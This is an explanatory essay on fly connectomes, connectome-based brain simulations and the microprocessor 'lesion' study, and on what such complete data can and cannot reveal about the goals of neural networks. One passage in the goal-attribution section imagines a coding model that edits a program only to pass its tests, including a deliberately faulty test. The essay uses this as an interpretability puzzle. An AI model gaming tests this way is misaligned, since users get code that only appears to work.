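# What complete insect connectomes teach about attributing goals to fully inspectable neural networks

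## What does it mean to have complete access to a brain or a neural network?

A connectome is a map of all the neurons in a nervous system and of the synapses, or contact points, between them. Biologists have published several for the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster*, an animal that courts, fights, navigates and remembers what it has learned. Similarly, some artificial intelligence developers release their models for download with every internal number included. However, neither a connectome nor a model file has an entry that specifies the goals of the fly or the model.

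Neuroscientists were arguing over the value of connectomes before anyone had one for a fly. In 2012 Sebastian Seung, who later helped to lead the mapping of the adult fly brain, debated J. Anthony Movshon of New York University. According to The Transmitter's *Connectomics 2.0*, Seung argued that a connectome could reveal the brain's computations, including perception and memory. Movshon answered that someone who knew every connection would still not know how electrical signals become thought and behaviour. The argument has continued since the maps arrived, partly over what a map contains and partly over what counts as understanding.

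### How biologists map a nervous system

A neuron receives signals through branches called dendrites and sends them out along a branched fibre called the axon. At a typical synapse, one neuron releases a chemical called a neurotransmitter, which makes the next neuron more or less likely to fire. A neuron may connect with thousands of others, and the fibres that link them are too thin for a traditional light microscope to resolve.

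Electron microscopes can resolve a brain's fibres and synapses. *From Pixels to Minds* (Jain and Lichtman, 2026) describes two ways of using one. In the first, a machine cuts the brain into slices about a thousandth as thick as a hair, and the microscope images them one by one. In the second, the microscope scans the face of an uncut block, a machine removes the top layer, and the two steps repeat hundreds or thousands of times. Either way, a computer aligns the images into a stack, and a neural network marks which pixels belong to which cell, following each fibre from one image to the next. Other software finds the synapses. The tracing software sometimes breaks one neuron into pieces or fuses two neighbours into one, so people have to find and fix these errors on screen, a step called proofreading.

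The first connectome, published in 1986, predates all of that software. It mapped *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a millimetre-long worm with 302 neurons and about 7,600 connections, by the count in Gizmodo's *First Complete Map of a Fly Brain Has Uncanny Similarities to AI*. Kyllmann and Keesey (2026), in *Connectomes*, describe a decade of work in which researchers traced neurons with felt-tip pens on printed micrographs. The first connectome of an insect brain came nearly four decades later. Winding, Pedigo and colleagues (2023), in *The connectome of an insect brain*, spent twelve years mapping the brain of a six-hour-old fruit fly larva, and found 3,016 neurons and about 548,000 synapses.

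The adult fly brain has about 46 times as many neurons as the larval one. In *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain*, Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues (2024) reported 139,255 neurons with 54.5 million synapses between them. They estimated that proofreading took 33 person-years, shared among research groups, paid staff and volunteers. Their map left out the ventral nerve cord, the insect's counterpart of a spinal cord, which contains most of the neurons that move a fly's legs and wings. They acknowledged that one could reasonably require a map to include the cord before calling it a connectome.

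Two teams have since each mapped a single fly's brain and nerve cord together. Berg, Beckett and colleagues (2025), in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome of the Drosophila male central nervous*, reconstructed a male with 166,691 neurons. They ran seven electron microscopes for 13 months, then spent about 44 person-years on proofreading. A journal published their work on 3 September 2026, according to Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system includes all 166,000*. Bates, Phelps and colleagues (2026) had published a female connectome that June, in *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome*. They cut 7,010 slices, and 155 proofreaders checked the reconstruction of roughly 160,000 neurons.

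These maps are more complete for neurons than for synapses. Berg and colleagues traced both ends of a synaptic connection to proofread neurons in 40.1 per cent of cases. Bates and colleagues, who counted any cell they had identified, matched both ends in 18 per cent. Many of the unmatched ends are on fine branches that nobody has yet joined to a parent cell. Strong links are still likely to appear in the maps, because the neurons they join usually share many synapses. Dorkenwald and colleagues judge that their own map includes nearly every link of ten synapses or more. The maps can miss weaker links, so finding no link between two neurons is only modest evidence that they do not communicate.

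The adult brain map also lacks electrical synapses, which pass current directly from cell to cell, and its label for each neuron's transmitter is a statistical prediction from the images. A connectome is made from a dead animal, so it shows the wiring at a single moment and contains no record of neurons firing.

### A network small enough to read whole

Mathematically, the fly map is a table. The Transmitter describes a grid of about 139,000 rows and as many columns, with a row and a column for each neuron. Each cell gives the strength of the connection between two neurons, and most cells are zero because most pairs of neurons aren't connected.

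An artificial neural network is a set of similar tables with a rule for using them. For example, a network might have three units, A, B and C, where A and B both feed into C. The connection from A to C has a strength, or weight, of 2, and the connection from B to C has a weight of −3. The rule is that C multiplies each incoming value by its weight, adds the results, and outputs the total, or zero if the total is negative.

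Suppose A registers how sweet a piece of food is and B how bitter. For a food with sweetness 4 and bitterness 1, C outputs 2 × 4 − 3 × 1 = 5. For a second food, with sweetness 3 and bitterness 3, the sum is 2 × 3 − 3 × 3 = −3, so C outputs 0. Each calculation from input to output is a forward pass. The values the units take during a pass are their activations: 4, 1 and 5 for the first food, and 3, 3 and 0 for the second. The weights, 2 and −3, are the same in both passes. In a real network, a training program sets the weights by adjusting them in small steps until the network's outputs score well on some measure.

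Someone given only the two weights and the rule could compute C for any input. They could not tell that A had anything to do with sweetness, because that depends on what A is connected to.

Unlike the 2 in this example, a number in the fly's table is a synapse count, and Kyllmann and Keesey warn that synapse counts do not translate directly into functional weights. "Complete access" therefore has to be defined for each case. For a connectome, it means access to the structure, with the gaps already described, but not to any activity. For a downloaded model, it means access to the weights and to the activations on any input the researcher tries, and the freedom to change any part and run the model again.

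A language model does the same kind of arithmetic with billions of weights. Software cuts the input text into words and fragments of words and turns them into lists of numbers. Those numbers pass through many layers of units, and the model then outputs a probability for every fragment that might come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The text that the model works from at any moment is its context, which consists of the system prompt (standing instructions from whoever deployed it), the user's messages, results from tools such as a search engine, and the model's own earlier output. Two people who use the same model at the same time share its weights, but their different contexts produce different activations.

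Nobody can make sense of billions of numbers by reading them one at a time. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a trained network's behaviour by its internal representations and computations, have built tools to interpret them, and two of these tools recur in arguments about goals. One is the probe, a small classifier trained to read a chosen piece of information from a network's activations. A researcher might record activations while a model reads thousands of statements, label each statement true or false, and train the probe to predict the label from the activations. If the probe succeeds on statements that were not in its training data, the activations contain information that correlates with the label, though the model may not use that information.

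To find out what the model uses, researchers have to intervene, which means deliberately changing a component to see what the change causes. Activation patching is an intervention that copies activations from one run of a model into another. In the three-unit network's run on the bitter food, C was 0. Replacing B's value of 3 with the 1 from the other run raises C to 2 × 3 − 3 × 1 = 3. Replacing only A's value of 3 with the other run's 4 gives a sum of 2 × 4 − 3 × 3 = −1, so C stays at 0. The difference in bitterness therefore silenced C. Biologists also intervene by switching off chosen neurons in living flies, but never in the fly whose brain they sliced.

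### What it is to attribute a goal

Attributing a belief to a system means claiming that it takes the world to be a certain way. Attributing a goal to it means claiming that its behaviour is organised to bring about a particular state of affairs, even when the starting point or obstacles change. People make these claims to explain what a system has done or to predict what it will do.

Suppose a fly larva has encountered an odour together with sugar and now crawls towards that odour whenever it can. The everyday explanation is that the larva believes the odour leads to food and wants the food. Winding and colleagues mapped much of the relevant circuitry. Some neurons represent the learned value of a stimulus, and a separate brain region encodes innate values. Both feed into a class of convergence neurons. Earlier experiments had shown that one type of convergence neuron combines the two values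 and can make the animal approach or avoid a stimulus. This explains reasonably well how the larva steers, but leaves open whether it wants food or only more of the odour, since either goal would produce the same crawl in this case.

An experimenter could test whether a larva is after the odour or the food by letting it reach the odour and find no sugar there. If it is after the odour, it should stay, and if it is after food, it should eventually leave to look elsewhere. Even if it left, a sceptic could reply that the odour had lost its learned value and that nothing in the larva had ever represented food itself.

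The same thing happens with a language model. Suppose a user asks one to repair a program that fails its tests, and the model edits the code until every test passes. Its goal may have been a working program, or it may have been only to pass the tests. The user could plant a faulty test, one that only an incorrect program would pass, and see whether the model objects to the test or changes the program to satisfy it. If it changes the program, it may be aiming only to pass the tests, or it may be aiming at working code and have failed to notice the fault. A claim about its goal therefore depends on a claim about what it believed. The passed tests alone can't distinguish these cases, but a probe that detected whether the model's activations registered the fault would help somewhat.

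### Three questions inside "understanding"

People who say they understand a brain or a model may mean that they can simulate it, explain how it computes its behavior, or identify its goals. Someone who can do one of these may not be able to do the others.

Jain and Lichtman come close to equating understanding a neural circuit with being able to simulate it. They propose to measure understanding by whether researchers can simulate the circuit's activity, predict the effects of silencing neurons or cutting connections, and generate realistic artificial connectomes. This is a demanding standard for brains, and simulations built on connectomes have so far met only parts of it. Jain and Lichtman prefer it to the older hope of a neat explanation because evolution accumulates many small changes, and the result may have no account simple enough for a person to hold in mind.

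But a downloaded language model meets their standard too easily. Running the file reproduces the model's behaviour, because the file is the model, and anyone can delete a unit, run the model again and see what changes. If simulation and perturbation were enough for understanding, every open model would be understood on the day of its release, even by people who had never looked inside it. Hardly anyone who works on these systems would accept that, and researchers in mechanistic interpretability would have little left to do if it were true.

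The simulator lacks an account of how the system computes. For the three-unit network, that account fits in one sentence: C weighs sweetness against bitterness and gives bitterness 1.5 times as much weight. No one has a comparable account of a large model. The problem also occurs outside brains and AI, since complete data on a microprocessor did not explain how it worked either.

We may know how a system computes without knowing what its goal is, or whether it has one. We can see every step of the small network, and saying that it "wants" sweet food would add nothing to the formula. If something blocks its output, it has no other way to bring the food nearer. The larva and the coding model are harder cases because they can change course, and a correct description of the steering circuit or the code-editing computation could still be consistent with more than one goal. People can also identify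 goals correctly without knowing the mechanism. A dog owner who has never heard of a synapse can predict that the dog will go round the fence to fetch the ball.

Evidence about mechanism can still count against a goal attribution. If researchers patched out everything in the coding model's activations that registered the faulty test, and its edits stayed the same, the claim that it was aiming for a correct program would lose much of its support. Simulation also helps, because it lets researchers try thousands of starting points and obstacles. They still have to choose which trials to use to distinguish one goal from another, so they need candidate goals in mind before they open the file.

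## What can be predicted from an insect's complete wiring diagram?

When Seung and Movshon debated connectomes in 2012, neither could point to a fly prediction that had succeeded or failed. According to The Transmitter, the neuroscientists Cori Bargmann and Eve Marder asked in a 2013 *Nature Methods* commentary what else researchers would need to know to build an informative model, such as whether each connection excites or inhibits the neuron that receives it. Researchers have since tested enough predictions from fly connectomes to judge both sides. The predictions have done better than a sceptic in 2012 might have expected, but nearly all of them needed information that the connectome does not contain.

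### Two neurons, one wiring diagram

A circuit of two neurons shows why it matters so much whether synapses excite or inhibit. Suppose neurons X and Y each make 20 synapses onto the other, and each also receives a steady input of 4 from elsewhere. At each step, a neuron's output is its steady input plus twice the other neuron's last output if the synapses excite, or minus twice that output if they inhibit. Outputs can't fall below 0 or rise above 10.

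Suppose first that both connections inhibit, and that X starts at 2 and Y at 1. X's next output is 4 − 2 × 1 = 2, and Y's is 4 − 2 × 2 = 0. With Y silent, X rises to 4 and then keeps Y at 0. If the starting values are swapped, Y ends at 4 and X at 0. The pair works as a switch, with one neuron on and the other off.

Now suppose both connections are excitatory. From the same start, X goes to 4 + 2 × 1 = 6 and Y to 4 + 2 × 2 = 8. One step later both reach the ceiling of 10 and stay there. The two circuits would have identical tables of synapse counts, with 20 in each direction.

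Predicting the circuit's behavior requires the strengths of the connections as well as their signs. If both connections inhibit but each synapse has a quarter of the effect, each neuron subtracts only half of the other's output. Both then settle at about 2.7, and the circuit no longer acts as a switch. Anyone simulating a fly's brain has to fill in signs and strengths for millions of connections.

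### Simulating the whole brain

In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) simulated 127,400 neurons of the adult fly with a very simple model called leaky integrate-and-fire. Each incoming signal pushes a neuron's voltage up or down, and between signals the voltage leaks back to a resting level, here −52 millivolts. If it reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron fires, sends a signal to every neuron it connects to, and resets.

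The size of each signal was the number of synapses in the connection multiplied by 0.275 millivolts, the model's only free parameter. The signal was positive if the sending neuron's predicted transmitter excites and negative if it inhibits. The other biophysical values came from earlier experiments and models. Every neuron had the same threshold and timing, and none fired until something stimulated it.

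The team tested the model mainly on feeding. A hungry fly that tastes sugar extends its proboscis, the jointed mouthpart it eats with, and a motor neuron called MN9 lifts the largest segment. When the researchers switched on the sugar-sensing neurons in the simulation, MN9 fired in every run. When they randomly shuffled the connection strengths, MN9 fired in only 1 of 100 shuffled versions. The result depended on the fly's actual wiring, not just on a large network with roughly the right mix of strong and weak connections.

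The researchers' largest experiment used optogenetics, which genetically alters chosen neurons so that light makes them fire. They activated 106 cell types in living flies, one type at a time, and watched for movement of the proboscis. The model had predicted that 11 types would produce movement, and 10 did. Of the 95 types it had predicted would have no effect, 4 moved the proboscis. The model was therefore 95 per cent accurate, but because few cell types move the proboscis, predicting "no effect" every time would have been 87 per cent accurate. It is more impressive that the model identified 10 of the 14 types that produced movement, with one false alarm.

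Some of the other predictions would have been hard to guess. Ir94e neurons, a group of taste neurons named after a receptor they carry, respond to low concentrations of salt, and earlier work had suggested that they help attract flies to salt. In the simulation, they suppressed MN9, though less strongly than bitter-sensing neurons did. Experiments in living flies agreed with this. Activating either group stopped many flies from extending the proboscis to weak sugar water, but only the bitter-sensing neurons stopped them from extending it to a strong solution.

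The grooming circuit is an even better example, because the raw synapse counts are misleading. Two groups of sensory neurons in the antennae connect directly to a neuron that triggers antennal grooming, one with 103 synapses and the other with 78. The simulation predicted that only the first group would strongly activate this neuron, and recordings from flies confirmed it, though the counts alone would probably lead someone to expect both groups to activate it. In the model, the second group also excites three neurons that inhibit the grooming neuron and cancel the direct signal. The team had not yet tested that explanation in a fly.

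In total, Shiu and colleagues checked 164 predictions against experiments, and 91 per cent held. The figure drops to 84 per cent without the 106-type experiment, which had many easy negatives. Even that is high for a model that treats every neuron as identical.

Some of the model's failures have likely explanations. Activating a cell type called Phantom makes a real fly extend its proboscis, but had no effect in the simulation. Phantom inhibits a second neuron, which inhibits a third that drives feeding. In a living brain, Phantom may allow the third neuron to fire by silencing the second. In the model, every neuron is silent at rest, so the second neuron isn't inhibiting the third to begin with. The model also missed Usnea, a cell type that flies need for normal feeding. Disrupting a gene that neurons use to make neuropeptides, signalling molecules that can act well beyond a single synapse,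 affected feeding much as silencing Usnea did. Usnea may therefore act through neuropeptides, and the wiring diagram doesn't show where those go.

The model also leaves out hunger. Shiu and colleagues had found in earlier work that hunger acts mainly on the sugar-sensing neurons. Whoever runs the simulation sets those neurons' firing rates by hand and so, in effect, decides how hungry the fly is. This limits what we can learn about goals from the model. It predicts which neurons will extend the proboscis once sugar-sensing neurons fire, but a fixed reflex would also extend the proboscis, and the simulation has no body with which to look for food that is out of reach.

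### A model that had to learn its job

Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) dealt with the missing numbers differently in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*. They modelled the motion-detecting part of the fly's visual system as a network of 45,669 neurons of 64 cell types. They took the connections and synapse counts from the connectome, and the sign of each connection (excitatory or inhibitory) from gene expression data. They did not know each cell type's response speed or resting voltage, or the strength of a single synapse between one type and another. They assumed that neurons of the same type are alike, which left 734 numbers to estimate, compared with more than a million without a connectome.

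The team set the 734 numbers by training the network to estimate how each part of the image was moving in video clips. A program adjusted the numbers to reduce the network's errors, much as developers train AI models. They trained 50 models this way, without using any recordings of neural activity, and then compared the ten that performed best with measurements from 26 earlier studies.

Earlier experiments had shown whether 32 of the cell types respond more to light getting brighter or dimmer. The typical prediction across the models was right for all 32. The models also correctly predicted that T4 and T5, the fly's known motion detectors, are sensitive to the direction of motion and that the cells feeding into them are not.

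However, the researchers had trained the network to perform the circuit's task. To test how much this mattered, they kept the complete wiring and gave the unknown quantities random values instead of trained ones. These untrained networks still predicted responses to brightening and dimming well, but they predicted responses to the direction of motion poorly. The wiring narrowed the possibilities, and much of the remaining predictive accuracy came from the researchers' knowledge of the task.

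Lappalainen and colleagues knew the circuit's task because biologists had already studied motion vision in flies for decades. With an unfamiliar circuit, they would have had to guess the task, and a wrong guess might have produced a network with the same wiring that did the wrong task quite well. Motion detection is also only one of the computations this part of the brain performs, as they acknowledge. Their success therefore can't show that a connectome reveals a circuit's purpose, because they supplied that purpose themselves.

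These results suggest a way to test a guess about purpose. Among the 50 models, those that detected motion better also tended to have more realistic T4 and T5 neurons. Researchers with several candidate tasks could train a set of models on each task and see which set best matched recordings from the living brain. They could not do this from the wiring alone.

Even wiring and task together did not determine how every neuron would respond. T4c, a subtype of motion detector, responds to upward motion in real flies. It also preferred upward motion in some of the trained models, but in others it preferred downward motion, and in a third group it had no preferred direction. Compared with the upward group, average error on the motion task was only 0.4 per cent higher in the downward group and about 1 per cent higher in the third. Someone without recordings from T4c neurons would have had only a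 slight reason to choose the correct group.

The upward and downward models differed in two types of cell that feed into T4c. In one group, the first type responded to brightening and the second to dimming, and in the other group these preferences were reversed. Recording from T4c alone would be enough to identify the correct group, because every model with the right T4c response also had the right responses in the two input types.

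Manuel Beiran and Ashok Litwin-Kumar studied the general version of this problem in a 2025 paper on predicting activity in networks with a known connectome. *Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap* summarises theoretical work showing that a fixed wiring diagram often permits many patterns of activity, but that recording a small subset of the neurons can determine which one actually occurs. Researchers therefore have to record from some of the brain to make use of a map, but not all of it.

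How well a wiring diagram predicts neurons' responses also depends on how densely the neurons are connected. Lappalainen and colleagues showed this with artificial networks that recognise handwritten digits. They treated one network as the brain, then trained a second network with the same connections on the same task. When the networks had 10 per cent of the possible connections, the responses of matching neurons had a typical correlation of 0.85. At 80 per cent, it fell to 0.38, because more connection strengths were unknown and there were more ways to do the task. When they also supplied rough estimates of the strengths, the correlation stayed above 0.9 at every density. Fly brains are very sparsely connected, so they are among the easier cases to predict.

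### Proposing a function from the wiring

Some researchers have inferred what neurons do directly from the wiring diagram, without simulation. By 2024, physiologists had recorded visual responses from fewer than a fifth of the 200 or more cell types in the fly's optic lobe, the part of the brain that first processes vision. They had never recorded from Dm3 neurons, which anatomists had known about since 1970. *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram* (Seung, 2024) predicts what these neurons do.

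Dm3 neurons get their strongest input from cells called Tm1, and there is one Tm1 cell for each point in the fly's compound eye. Seung traced each Dm3 neuron's Tm1 inputs to a short row of neighbouring points. A neuron that adds up signals from such a row should respond best to a line or edge lying along it. The rows of the three types of Dm3 neuron lie along the three axes of the eye's hexagonal grid. Each type also connects mainly to cells that prefer other angles, and probably inhibits them, which would sharpen their preferences. Seung concluded that Dm3 neurons help the fly see shapes. Kyllmann and Keesey report that recordings from living flies later verified this.

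Seung's prediction relied on earlier recordings, which showed that a Tm1 cell responds to roughly one point of the image. Without them, he would have known that a Dm3 neuron collects signals from a row of Tm1 cells, but not that the row corresponded to a line in the world. Kyllmann and Keesey's description of the prediction as coming from connectomics alone is therefore slightly overstated.

Seung acknowledged that he could not settle what a cell type called LC10e detects. It receives input from two kinds of neuron that he predicted would detect lines at different angles. LC10e may detect corners if it fires only when both kinds are active, but if either is enough, it responds to a line at either angle. The answer depends partly on its firing threshold, which isn't visible in an electron microscope image.

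The TuTuA neurons are a real version of the two-neuron switch. Two channels in the fly's visual system, LC10a and LC10c, carry information about objects the size of another fly. One type of TuTuA neuron receives input from LC10a and inhibits LC10c, and the other does the reverse, which suggested that each channel can shut the other off. The connectome also linked the circuit to neurons involved in aggression, so researchers predicted that an aggressive state would affect the switch. Schretter and colleagues then used light to make flies aggressive and, according to Kyllmann and Keesey, found that the aggressive behaviour depended on the switch.

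But the wiring suggests a switch only if the TuTuA neurons inhibit the LC10 neurons. They release glutamate, which in flies can excite or inhibit, depending on the receptor on the receiving neuron. If it excited the LC10 neurons, the same diagram would suggest that the two channels switch on together.

Confirmed predictions like these are good evidence that wiring can reveal functions researchers had not suspected. They don't show how often this happens, because Kyllmann and Keesey reviewed what connectomes have achieved and did not count failed predictions. In many of their cases, the wiring instead helped explain something other methods had already found, such as how flies steer towards a chosen heading. John Tuthill, a neuroscientist at the University of Washington, told The Transmitter that most published models had predicted simple functions that researchers already understood from recordings.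 His own group has since gone further, using a simulation of the nerve cord to predict that an untested neuron, DNb08, would produce rhythmic leg movements. It did so when the researchers activated it with light.

### Similar wiring, different responses

Timothy Currier and Thomas Clandinin of Stanford University compared the connections of many visual cell types in flies with the cells' recorded responses. Simulations had largely succeeded in predicting whether a cell responds more strongly to light or dark spots, but they did worse on finer details. For example, many models assume that a larger neuron responds to a larger part of the visual field, but Currier and Clandinin did not find that relationship. Cell types that shared some connections, such as input from the same type of cell, did not necessarily respond alike. Currier told The Transmitter that "similar connectivity does not allow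 you to predict similarities in function."

This finding is compatible with the Dm3 result, and Kyllmann and Keesey cite Currier and Clandinin's own study as confirming the Dm3 prediction. Seung made that prediction by following a strong, orderly set of connections from cells whose responses he already knew, rather than by comparing Dm3 neurons with another cell type that has similar wiring. An inference from wiring is much less secure where the inputs are weaker or more mixed, or where nobody has recorded from them. Clandinin thinks a simulation from wiring gives a sketch of what a brain area does but becomes unreliable for single cells.

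Two similarly connected cells might behave differently for many reasons. The table is based on the lists of missing information in Kyllmann and Keesey, Shiu and colleagues, and The Transmitter.

| Missing from a connectome | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Whether a synapse excites or inhibits | Software predicts the transmitter from images and makes some errors. The effect also depends on the receptor. |
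| The strength of a synapse | Two connections with equal counts can differ in their receptors and in how readily they release transmitter. |
| Electrical synapses | They can provide a second route between neurons, which a map of chemical synapses does not show. |
| Neuromodulators and neuropeptides | They change how whole circuits respond, for example in hungry or aggressive animals, and can act at a distance. |
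| The properties of each neuron | Cells differ in threshold, in speed and in how much they fire at rest. |
| Changes over time | Learning alters synapses, and a map records one moment. |
| Glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells | Some types regulate how synapses transmit signals. |

Better imaging may fill in some of these rows. Researchers at the Janelia Research Campus are developing markers that would identify electrical synapses in a connectome. Other rows, such as the current level of a neuromodulator, describe the state of a living animal, so a more detailed map of a dead animal would not provide them.

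### Measuring what each neuron does to the others

Researchers could try to measure the strength of every connection rather than infer it from anatomy. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* (Pospisil, Aragon and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to do this. The effectome is a table like the connectome, but each entry gives the causal effect of one neuron on another instead of a synapse count.

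To test whether one neuron, X, affects another, Y, Pospisil and colleagues would make X sensitive to light and shine a randomly flickering laser on it while recording from Y. Seeing whether X and Y fire together isn't enough, because an unrecorded third neuron may drive both. That neuron has no influence on the laser, so if Y's activity follows the flicker, the laser must have affected Y through X.

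The size of X's effect on Y is the laser's effect on Y divided by its effect on X. If each extra unit of laser light adds 2 spikes per second to X and 1 to Y, then each extra spike in X causes half a spike in Y. If the hidden neuron makes X and Y rise and fall together but X has no effect on Y, the laser will change X but not Y, and the ratio will be zero. Statisticians call the laser an instrumental variable, and economists use the same method when they can't run an experiment.

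Estimating every neuron's direct effect on every other from scratch would take an impossible amount of data, because a brain of more than 100,000 neurons has over ten billion ordered pairs. Only about 0.01 per cent of those pairs share a synapse, however, so the researchers start by assuming that unconnected neurons have almost no direct effect on each other. For connected pairs, the initial estimate is proportional to the synapse count and is positive or negative depending on the predicted transmitter. Measurements then correct these estimates, and with enough data they can replace the connectome-based estimates completely. In a simulated fly brain, starting this way reduced the estimation error at least tenfold for the same amount of data.

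Pospisil and colleagues also used the connectome to decide which neurons to measure first. They looked for patterns of activity that the wiring would sustain most strongly, and found that each involved a fairly small group of neurons. Researchers could therefore build an effectome from many small experiments on different flies.

The proposal supports part of what Seung and Movshon each argued in 2012, because the map makes the experiment feasible but doesn't replace it. So far the evidence that the method works comes from simulations built from the connectome itself, where the connectome would be expected to be a helpful guide. The method also approximates the brain with a linear model, in which doubling a neuron's activity always doubles its effect. A firing threshold breaks that rule, though Pospisil and colleagues found that the method could still recover a linear approximation of a more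 realistic simulation. They also expect the effects to vary with the state of the nervous system, so a table of effects measured in resting flies may be wrong for flies that are hungry or fighting.

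## Why did complete data on a microprocessor not explain how it works?

When a prediction from a fly connectome fails, researchers can usually blame something the map left out, such as a neuropeptide or the strength of a synapse. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) studied a 1970s computer chip for which no such data were missing. They had its complete wiring and a record of what every part was doing at every moment, and they could disable any part. When they applied the standard methods of neuroscience to the chip, the results looked surprisingly like results from brains but did not explain how the chip works.

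The two researchers chose a chip because engineers already know how it works. A neuroscientist who tries a new method on a brain has no known answer to check the result against. In *The Neurophysiology of Classical Computation*, Jonas calls the problem circular because researchers can't test their algorithms without the data, and can't tell whether the data will be useful without tested algorithms.

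### Lazebnik's radio

Yuri Lazebnik had made a similar argument about a simpler machine in *Can a biologist fix a radio?* (2002). He studied how cells kill themselves, a field that was producing about 10,000 papers a year and, he thought, a good deal of confusion. His high school mathematics teacher had recommended testing an approach on a problem with a known solution, so he imagined a team of biologists trying to repair his broken transistor radio.

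The biologists would buy a large supply of identical working radios, sort the parts by shape and colour, and remove them one at a time. One biologist would find that disconnecting a long metal rod stops the music, and would name it the Most Important Component. A rival would find that some radios play without the rod but need a piece of graphite instead. After a long dispute, a third researcher would discover a switch that determines which of the two a radio needs. An engineer would probably have recognised from the start that the rod and the graphite were aerials and that the switch selected the waveband.

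The biologists' catalogue would be enough to repair the radio if one part had visibly burnt out, but it would not help if several adjustable parts were out of tune, because neither their appearance nor their connections would show the problem. Lazebnik thought biologists needed something like the formal language of engineers. A circuit diagram gives the value of each component, and an engineer can recognize a familiar module, such as an amplifier, in the diagram of an unfamiliar device.

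*The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* (Brown, 2014) tells a similar story about a computer. One of its imaginary neuroscientists finds a spot in the processor that becomes active when certain numbers come up, and concludes that it must be a number area. Another collects a hundred computers damaged by hammer blows and works out which damage goes with which fault. Jonas and Kording actually carried out experiments like these on a microprocessor.

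### The chip and the answer key

The chip was the MOS 6502, which ran the Apple I, the Commodore 64 and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari games console. It has 3,510 transistors, which are switches where the voltage on one terminal controls whether current can flow between the other two. An earlier project had removed the chip's casing with hot acid, photographed the silicon through a microscope, and traced the wires using software and human labellers, much as biologists trace neurons.

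Unlike a fly connectome, this map was detailed enough to run as a simulation. The simulation calculated the voltage on every wire and the state of every transistor, producing about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second. Jonas and Kording treated three video games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as the chip's behaviours and simulated ten seconds of each. Nobody played the games, because the simulator was too slow and had no joystick, so the data mostly cover the games starting up.

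The researchers also said in advance what a good explanation would look like. The chip repeatedly fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it into signals that switch on the right parts, and carries it out. An instruction might tell it to add the numbers in two registers, which are small stores that hold one byte each. An adder does the sum, and the next instruction might save the result to memory. The adder is made of one-bit adders, which are made of logic gates, each built from a few transistors. The researchers wanted to know whether the methods of neuroscience would lead anyone to this explanation, which electrical engineering students learn.

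### What the wiring and the recordings showed

To analyze the wiring, Jonas and Kording used results from an algorithm they had run on the region around three of the registers. The algorithm groups parts with similar connections, as biologists do to find cell types. One group contained transistors that store information in time with the chip's clock. Two others mostly contained inverters, which turn a high voltage into a low one and vice versa. The chip has only one physical type of transistor, but someone unfamiliar with it might conclude from these groups that it has several. The groups give some information about what their members do, but not about how those functions fit together to carry out an instruction.

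The next method was the tuning curve, which plots how strongly a neuron responds to different values of a stimulus. The researchers counted each switch from off to on as a spike and plotted every transistor's spike rate against the brightness of the pixel most recently drawn on the screen. A few transistors were strongly tuned, and some clearly spiked most at one brightness, as a neuron in the visual system might. None of the five tuned transistors shown in the paper is directly involved in setting a pixel's brightness. The researchers suspected that the tuning came from differences between stages of the game. If the picture and the calculations both change from one stage to the next, a transistor's activity can vary with the brightness without helping to produce it.

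They also measured how strongly transistors' switching was correlated. In a sample of 64 transistors, most pairs showed little or no correlation, which suggests that each acts independently. However, a model that assumed independence was badly wrong about how often many of them switched at once. Brain recordings show the same combination of weak pairwise and strong overall correlation, and neuroscientists often hope to use it to learn how neurons interact. The chip's parts produce this pattern even though they interact in a very simple way, so the pattern alone reveals little about the interactions behind it.

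Brain scanners and some electrodes measure the average activity of a region rather than the activity of single cells. When Jonas and Kording averaged the switching in different areas of the chip, they found rhythms that varied from area to area, with a spread of frequencies much like the brain's. Some neuroscientists interpret such rhythms as a sign of how regions communicate. In the chip, they are by-products of the computation and are little help in working out where information is going.

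The researchers then used these regional averages to estimate which parts of the chip influence which others. Their method, Granger causality, tests whether one region's past activity improves predictions of another region's activity, beyond what the second region's own past provides. It correctly found that the registers affect the accumulator, the register that stores the results of arithmetic. But in *Pitfall* it missed the accumulator's effect on the other registers, and in *Donkey Kong* it linked two parts of the decoder that work independently. In a study of a brain, nobody would have had the circuit diagram needed to tell the correct links from the false ones.

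The last method, dimensionality reduction, analysed all 3,510 transistors at once. It summarised their activity in *Space Invaders* as a mixture of six patterns, which the researchers compared with 25 signals they knew the chip contained. Two patterns followed the chip's clock, and another followed the signal that switches it between reading from memory and writing to it. This was arguably the most successful analysis, because it recovered real signals, but the researchers recognised them only because they had a list to compare against. Knowing that a chip has a clock and uses a memory also explains little about what it does with the numbers it reads.

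### The Donkey Kong transistor

All the activity analyses relied on observing the chip. Neuroscientists generally trust interventions more. The classic intervention is the lesion, in which a researcher destroys part of a brain and sees what the animal can no longer do. Jonas and Kording lesioned every transistor in turn by forcing it permanently on. If the chip then never drew a game's first frame, they counted it as unable to run that game.

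Of these lesions, 1,565 had no effect, 1,560 stopped all three games, 200 stopped two, and 186 stopped only one. A transistor whose lesion stops only *Donkey Kong* could easily be mistaken for a "Donkey Kong transistor". In an interview quoted in SelfAwarePatterns' *Could a neuroscientist understand a microprocessor?* (2017), Jonas joked that a neuroscientist would attribute Mario's urge to fight the ape to such transistors.

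The two researchers call this finding "grossly misleading" because the transistors carry out simple functions that aren't specific to any game. For example, suppose a fault makes a mechanical adding machine always carry a 1 into the tens column. It still gets 7 + 5 = 12 right, because that sum needs a carried 1, but it gives 19 for 4 + 5. If two games relied on this machine, and one added 7 and 5 at startup while the other added 4 and 5, the first might run normally while the second crashed. The broken part would then seem specific to the second game, although both games use it. If a programmer changed the second game's numbers to ones that also need a carried 1, the same part would seem unnecessary.

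*The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) describes a simpler way to make the same error, which arises when one program happens to use an operation that another does not. In both cases, the lesion shows that the game needs the part under those conditions, but it is a fallacy to conclude that the part exists for that game.

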